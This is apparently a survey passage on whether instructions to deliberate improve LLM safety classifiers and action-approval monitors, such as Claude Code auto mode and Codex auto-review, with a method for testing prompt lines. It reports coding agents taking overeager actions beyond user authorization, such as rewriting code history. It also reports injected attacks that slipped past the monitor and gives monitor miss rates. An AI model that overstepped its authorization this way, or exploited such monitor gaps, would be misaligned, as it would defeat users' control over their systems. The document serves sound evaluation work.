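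In a follow-up study of text and image moderation, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) resampled the reasoning of GuardReasoner-VL-3B. This changed 2.5 percent of text verdicts, a lower rate than in the earlier study, and 7.8 percent of image verdicts, a higher rate. Longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct. Na's own label-only model, ResponseGuard-2B, scored 77.31 on harmful replies, against 76.56 for the reasoning model, and returned a verdict about 150 times faster. Na notes that this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the reasoning, as the two models also differ in their base model and training objective.

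Written reasoning can change many verdicts in a model that has had no special training. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on classifying texts either immediately or after writing an explanation. When it answered immediately, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others. Yet its overall accuracy was lower with reasoning, so it apparently also missed many more harmful texts. Reasoning seems to have made this model less likely to flag any text, safe or harmful.

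### Prompted models and the ranking of cases

Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy and how well the models' scores separated harmful texts from harmless ones. In the direct condition, they prefilled the reply up to the verdict and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". In the reasoning condition, the prompt asked for reasoning first, and they compared the same probabilities after the model had written its reasoning. None of the models in the table were trained specifically for moderation. The middle column gives the probability that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one. The last column gives recall at a threshold that flags at most 1 percent of harmless texts. Each cell shows the direct result followed by the result with reasoning.

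| Model | Accuracy | Correctly ordered pairs | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 80.1% → 73.3% | 21.7% → 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 88.2% → 85.2% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 87.6% → 85.5% | 33.5% → 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 88.5% → 88.6% | 32.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 87.9% → 88.2% | 36.1% → 24.1% |

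Reasoning raised accuracy in four of the five models but hardly improved the ordering in any of them. In the smallest model, accuracy rose by 11 points while the ordering got worse. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from a better threshold, which a developer could also get by adjusting the threshold for direct answers.

The ranking measures may be somewhat unfair to reasoning. Once a model has written that a text is dangerous, it gives "Unsafe" a probability close to 1, whether the case was obvious or doubtful. The score then reflects little of the model's uncertainty, so a strict threshold cannot separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts. A Llama-3-8B model that Chegini and colleagues trained on the GuardReasoner data had the same problem. It was more accurate with reasoning, but its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate was 13.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent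 when it answered directly.

GPT-4o improved more clearly when prompted to reason. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its average F1 on four benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 71.2, and that its area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 70.3 to 73.4. Reasoning evidently helped the model rank the cases, although a change of threshold may account for part of the larger gain in F1. An answer-only format could therefore hurt the performance of a prompted general-purpose model more than that of a trained classifier.

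Chegini and colleagues also told models to output "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure, from 60 to 99, an instruction that resembles a request for caution. With reasoning on, requiring 90 percent certainty raised recall at 1 percent false positives on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, from 21.5 to 40.1 percent for QwQ-32B and from 35.9 to 55.0 percent for K2-Think. When the same models had to answer directly, the instruction produced modest gains on some datasets and almost none on others.

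Shifting every score equally would not change this measure, so the instruction must have changed how the models ranked some cases. This happened mostly when they could write out their reasoning. Few other moderation experiments test the same instruction with and without written reasoning. However, this one has no control sentence of equal length, and its instruction states a standard of proof instead of asking for more thought.

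### Reasoning in training but not in the answer

A classifier can also learn from written reasoning even if it writes none before its verdict. Wen and colleagues created ThinkGuard by training Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, on examples with explanations from larger models. ThinkGuard states its verdict first and explains it afterward, so a user can stop the output after the verdict. Wen and colleagues compared ThinkGuard with the same base model trained on labels alone.

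| Benchmark | Labels only | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Average F1 | 72.3 | 74.8 |

ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict. The gain must therefore come from training, not from the "deliberative slow thinking" credited in the paper's subtitle. Training on explanations may have taught the model which features of a text matter. It also passed on knowledge, absent from the labels, from GPT-4o and a large DeepSeek model. ThinkGuard did slightly worse than the model trained only on labels on BeaverTails, the source of its training data, and better on only two of the three other benchmarks.

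Wen and colleagues also trained a version that wrote its reasoning before its verdict, where the reasoning could affect the answer. With 15,000 examples, this version was less accurate on BeaverTails than the one that gave its verdict first (78.1 percent compared with 81.2 percent).

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed the classifier in *DT-Guard* to be trained with reasoning and to answer without it. They trained versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying how many of the training examples included reasoning, and tested every version with reasoning off.

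| Training examples with reasoning | Average F1 without reasoning in the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| All | 82.8 |
| Half | 84.0 |
| All borderline cases and half of the rest | 86.0 |

Training on reasoning in every example hurt the model, probably because it had learned to depend on text that it could no longer write. A ban on reasoning may similarly harm a model that normally reasons first more than one trained to answer directly. Adding reasoning to every borderline case removed the drop in performance, but the result was only 0.4 points better than training without reasoning.

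Two further training stages raised the score to 87.8. The first focused on cases the model had always got wrong, and the second on cases where its verdict varied between attempts. Both used written reasoning, but Liu and colleagues did not run the same stages with labels alone, so the extra practice on hard cases could explain much of the improvement. DT-Guard also writes the user's intent and the risk category before its safety label. These words can influence the verdict, so the result does not apply directly to single-token output.

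Other researchers replace the written reasoning with hidden steps. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) first trained a Llama model to reason in writing, then gradually replaced the text with six steps in which the model feeds its final activations back in as input. The resulting classifier, CoLaGuard, scored 83.78, compared with 83.77 for GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing. CoLaGuard took 0.34 seconds to reach a verdict, and GuardReasoner took 4.4. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar model that learned from a written-reasoning model and beat it on six of nine prompt classification tests.

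When Sai and colleagues removed the hidden steps from the trained CoLaGuard, its score fell to 80.92. Extra sequential computation may therefore help moderation even when the model writes no explanation. But CoLaGuard was trained with those steps, and that alone could explain why removing them lowered its score. An instruction to deliberate cannot add such steps, because they require more passes through the layers before the verdict.

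### Familiar harms, new policies and unclear intent

The case for written reasoning is stronger when the rules change. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety dataset. One version was trained only on the labels, and others were also trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A "dual" version had reasoning in half of its training examples, with a marker indicating whether to reason. They tested all the versions on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies supplied in the prompt.

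| Training | Answer | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Direct | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | After reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | After one sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Dual | Direct | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Dual | After reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

The two dual rows come from the same model, so they isolate the effect of writing out reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning made no real difference on the standard benchmarks and added 1.3 points on custom policies. The first two rows differ in both training text and output, and the corresponding gains were 0.9 and 3.3 points. The dual model's direct answers were also better than the label-only model's on both kinds of test, so training on reasoning seems to have improved answers given without it, as with ThinkGuard.

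Nearly all the benefit of reasoning on custom policies came from one of the two test sets, where full reasoning raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2. Policies in this set can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by permitting slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. On the other set, which includes bans on financial and tax advice but overlaps more with the training categories, F1 rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. Reasoning may help a model follow a given policy when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

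Sreedhar and colleagues also argue that reasoning makes training more efficient. A model trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning scored 84.2 on the standard benchmarks, about the same as one trained on the full dataset. Training on 500 examples gave an average of 74.6, though one model reached 82.8 after 50 passes through its 500 examples. The main comparison does not include a label-only model trained on equally few examples, so it does not show that the reasoning was responsible for the efficiency. Na's label-only classifier also needed relatively little data, reaching 81.43 with a quarter of the GuardReasoner examples.

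Concealed or ambiguous intent may be another exception. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 78.71 on harmful prompts, against 75.91 for ResponseGuard. Na attributes most of this gap to images, but suggests that reasoning could help with text prompts whose purpose is unclear. A question about how a poison works might come from a student or from someone planning a crime, whereas the harm in a reply is usually visible in its text. The small gain from adding reasoning to DT-Guard's borderline cases is consistent with this suggestion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning when intent is unclear, since the first uses different models and the second changes only the training.

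A trained classifier that applies familiar rules loses almost no performance when it cannot write out its reasoning, so an instruction to deliberate has almost nothing to recover. The classifier loses a few points when the policy is unfamiliar, and prompted models such as GPT-4o may lose more. None of these studies tested whether "think twice" recovers any of that loss when the output is a single word. Even where written reasoning helps little, a sentence that clarifies the policy or moves the threshold could change a direct answer considerably, because neither effect depends on replacing the missing steps.

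## Safety prompts in deployed classifiers

Several companies publish the prompts their safety classifiers use. Some of these prompts tell the model to reason, even though the software reads the verdict from the first token of the output. Nobody appears to have published a test that isolates the effect of this instruction, but the templates and how the companies trained their models show what it could affect.

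### ShieldGemma's verdict and the steps after it

ShieldGemma is a family of open safety classifiers from Google with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt template, printed in *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), describes the model as a policy expert. It gives the user's message and then a safety principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the message violates the principle. The answer "must start with 'Yes' or 'No'", and only then should the model "walk through step by step to be sure we answer correctly".

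In this order, the steps can't make the answer correct, because the model chooses "Yes" or "No" before it writes any of them. The software doesn't need the steps either. It computes a score from the probabilities of the two possible first tokens:

score = [*p*(Yes)^(1/*T*) + α] / [*p*(Yes)^(1/*T*) + *p*(No)^(1/*T*) + 2α].

In the published tests, *T* was 1 and α was 0, so the score was the rescaled probability of "Yes". Higher values of either setting pull the scores toward 0.5. They don't change the order of the cases as long as other tokens have almost no probability.

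Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma calls this "scoring mode", and Zeng and colleagues strongly advise developers to use the model only this way. They trained it to output only "Yes" or "No", so its training never included writing out the steps it is prompted to take. If a developer lets it generate an explanation after the verdict, a human moderator could read the explanation and overrule the verdict. The score would stay the same, and the explanation would be weak evidence of how the model reached it, because the model generated the explanation with the verdict already in its context.

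The sentence that requests the steps, however, can affect the first token, because it is part of the prompt and comes after both the message and the principle. It might work as filler, or it might help in the way Chiang and Lee suggested for ratings, by making the model choose an answer that is easy to explain. But Zeng and colleagues' training template always contained the sentence, so the model was never trained on prompts without it. If deleting it now reduced accuracy, the loss might come from the unfamiliar prompt. A clean test would require a second model trained without the sentence, and the paper does not include one.

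The safety principle, by contrast, did vary between training examples, and Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to its wording.

Google later dropped the sentence. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image classifier whose prompt still requires "Yes" or "No" first but no longer mentions steps. The prompt now includes an instruction that the model's decision "should not include any interpretation outside of the safety policy", which is a standard of judgement rather than an instruction to make an effort. Google gives no reason for the change, and the two classifiers differ in too many other ways for their results to show whether it helped. Half of the new model's training examples included a short rationale, but the score still comes from "Yes" and "No" alone.

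### Llama Guard and models with a reasoning switch

The prompt for Meta's Llama Guard does not instruct the model to deliberate. As described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), it contains a list of forbidden categories, a statement of whose messages to judge, the conversation and an output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, on the first line and lists any violated categories on the second. The probability of the first token serves as the score. The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* keeps this structure.

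Llama Guard's policy comes before the conversation, where it can affect how the model processes each word, whereas ShieldGemma's comes after the message. Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard to depend on the policy. In some examples, they deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". The correct label for the same conversation then depended on which categories the prompt listed, so the model had to use the list to get both versions right. ShieldGemma's training did not make the correct label depend on "Walk through step by step" in a comparable way.

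Some newer classifiers can answer with or without written reasoning. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, includes several of their prompts. With reasoning on, the prompt for IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 includes instructions to "carefully analyze" the text and "reason through the evidence step by step". With reasoning off, IBM removes these instructions to deliberate and asks for the score "immediately without explanation".

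The template for NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B has the instruction to answer "after thinking about the request and response" in both modes, and a marker at the end switches reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the prompt is a real example of an instruction to deliberate with no room to do so. Comparing Nemotron's modes is also a cleaner experiment than comparing Granite's, where a difference could come from the reasoning or from the wording. If Nemotron does better with reasoning on, the phrase alone can't be the cause, because it is present in both modes.

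A request to reason makes more sense in a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis's policy for the model includes the instruction "Reason about edge cases, then output your decision" and allows only a short label as the final output. The model can follow this instruction because it reasons in a separate part of its output before giving the label.

### Two stages in Claude Code

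Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files for a user. In its auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve potentially risky actions, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands.

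Its prompt says the classifier should check the action against a list of block rules, then look for exceptions, then consider what the user authorized, and then decide. These steps are far more specific than "think twice". They also partly define the right answer, because an exception, such as one for installing software that the project already lists, overrides a block rule.

Two stages share this prompt, and only the final instruction differs. Stage 1 must answer yes or no in one token, without reasoning, and its instruction is to "err on the side of blocking". The action goes ahead if stage 1 answers no. If it answers yes, stage 2 receives the same input with a request for careful reasoning, and its verdict is final. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions, including a set of real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized.

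| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, stage 1 flags 850. Stage 2 clears 810 of these and leaves 40 blocked. Out of 100 overeager actions, stage 1 misses about 7 and stage 2 releases about 10 more. Of the actions it receives, stage 2 clears 95 percent of the harmless ones, but only 11 percent of the overeager ones and 4 percent of the synthetic leaks. If it were more lenient than stage 1 but could not tell these cases apart, it would clear all three kinds at the same rate.

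Signal detection measures lead to the same conclusion. On the overeager actions, d′ is about 2.9 for stage 1 and 3.6 for the full pipeline, and the criterion rises from −0.07 to 0.85. If Anthropic had kept only stage 1 and raised its threshold until it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, stage 1 would have caught about 59 percent of the overeager actions, by the same bell-curve formula. The full pipeline caught 83 percent. The formula is least reliable at very low rates such as 0.4 percent, so these figures are rough.

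The 52 overeager actions are also too few for precise rates. A miss rate of 17 percent corresponds to 9 actions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent for stage 1 corresponds to 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Anthropic tuned stage 1 on this set, which probably makes its result better than it would be on new cases. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

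### What the two stages leave untested

The comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberation, because Stage 2 adds reasoning before the answer and also replaces Stage 1's instruction to err toward blocking. Removing that cautious wording could account for part of the drop in false positives, and might have had a similar effect on a one-token answer.

Separating the effect of the cautious wording from the effect of written reasoning would take four versions of the prompt (with both, with each alone, and with neither), all tested on the same actions. Anthropic's figures cover two of the four. Stage 2 also receives only the actions that stage 1 flagged, so it can't catch any that stage 1 missed, and the miss rate could only stay the same or rise. A reasoning classifier that examined every action might catch some of the ones stage 1 missed.

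The figures also don't show whether the step-by-step process helps a one-token answer, because both stages include it. With only the rules and exceptions, Stage 1 might do just as well, or it might do worse because the process sets the order of priority among them.

Anthropic's account of the remaining errors suggests that more reasoning would not fix most of them. In the majority of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", and the agent then overwrites the code's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

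Changing the input had clearer effects. When the classifier could also read the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

### Later evaluations of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The tests produced 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81 percent of those that went beyond the user's authorization. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of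 the harmless ones.

The classifier blocked 29.7 percent of the dangerous actions and 31.9 percent of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about zero, so changing the threshold could not have helped on these cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Still, the classifier could not tell these actions apart even though it included a stage with written reasoning.

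Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026 and reported new tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In those tests, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89 percent), while paid testers asked to approve the same commands refused 143 (13.6 percent). In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) points out that 11 percent would still get through and asks for more independent confirmation.

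The most relevant new result comes from attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it rules for handling data and more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic gives no false-positive rates for this test, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the gain. None of the August results separates stage 1 from stage 2.

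Counts of blocked actions show even less about accuracy. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one denial.

OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex agent has no one-token stage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that always reasons, using GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. This is practical because most actions run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they need no review. In an example with 10,000 actions, only 720 reach the reviewer, and it rejects 7. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests and rejected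 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. The test cases differ from Anthropic's, so these figures can't be used to judge which design is better.

### A test for any line in a prompt

A developer who wants to know what a line such as "Think carefully before you answer" contributes can run the same labeled cases through several versions of the prompt:

- the original prompt;
- the prompt without the line;
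- the prompt with neutral text of the same length in place of the line, in several wordings;
- the prompt with the line moved to the other side of the case, and the same for the neutral text;
- the original and the version without the line again, this time with written reasoning allowed.

All but the last of these require the next token to be the verdict, as in the direct-answer tests by Chegini and colleagues. The developer should turn off hidden reasoning and record how much probability falls on other tokens, since a large share makes the rescaled score harder to trust.

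For models that don't provide token probabilities, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking for a graded score and applying one cutoff rule to every version. This is a fallback, because stated scores can be much less useful than token probabilities. When Chegini and colleagues relied on stated confidence and allowed at most 1 percent false positives, the models caught no positive cases on several datasets.

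The choice of cases matters as much as the prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used 60 combinations of prompt, reasoning effort and model to judge whether 600 answers were correct. All 60 agreed on 429 of them. Cases that easy can't show what a line in the prompt does, so the test needs plenty of borderline ones. It also needs roughly 220 harmful cases, four times as many as Anthropic had, to measure a miss rate of about 17 percent to within five percentage points.

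The same study reports a switch rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. It reveals the effect of a prompt line even when the line corrects some verdicts and spoils as many others, leaving accuracy the same. A high switch rate shows that the line changes verdicts, but not whether it improves them.

To find out whether the line improves discrimination, the developer has to compare the versions at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of harmful cases and flags 10 percent of harmless ones with the line, but catches 84 percent and flags 6 percent without it. The developer then raises the threshold for the version with the line until it also flags 6 percent of harmless cases. If it now catches 84 percent of harmful cases, the line only moved the threshold. If it catches 88 percent, the line improved the ranking of the cases,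 and the neutral texts show whether its length alone was enough to do that.

The versions with written reasoning need the same treatment, because reasoning tends to push scores toward 0 or 1. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the probability the model assigned to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent as the model reasoned. They also found that combining the scores from direct answers and from reasoning kept the advantages of both, so a combination is worth trying if neither is clearly better.

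| Result of the test | What to do with the line |
|---|---|
| Deleting it changes neither the ranking nor the threshold | Delete it |
| Neutral text of the same length works as well | Treat it as filler, and test again with each new model |
| It moves the threshold but not the ranking | Adjust the threshold directly, or state the default openly, as in "If unsure, answer yes" |
| It improves the ranking more than neutral text does | Keep it where it works best, and try naming the specific checks |
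| It helps only when the model can write out its reasoning | Keep it in a reasoning stage and delete it from a one-token stage |
| It makes the ranking worse | Delete it, even if accuracy at the current threshold is higher |

Developers who cannot access the classifier's scores have more reason to keep a prompt line that only moves the threshold, since wording may be their only way to adjust it. An explicit default label is still more predictable than "think carefully". Developers can test a fairness instruction the same way, while also measuring the gap between groups.

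If no wording improves the ranking, another model might. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the choice of model had a very large effect on discrimination (partial eta squared of 0.914, on a scale from 0 to 1), while the type of system prompt had a small one (0.080).

The test works best on general-purpose models. For a classifier trained with a fixed template, such as ShieldGemma, deleting a line also breaks the format the model learned. The developer should keep the published template, including the request for steps that nobody will read, unless a version without that request does at least as well on the developer's own cases.
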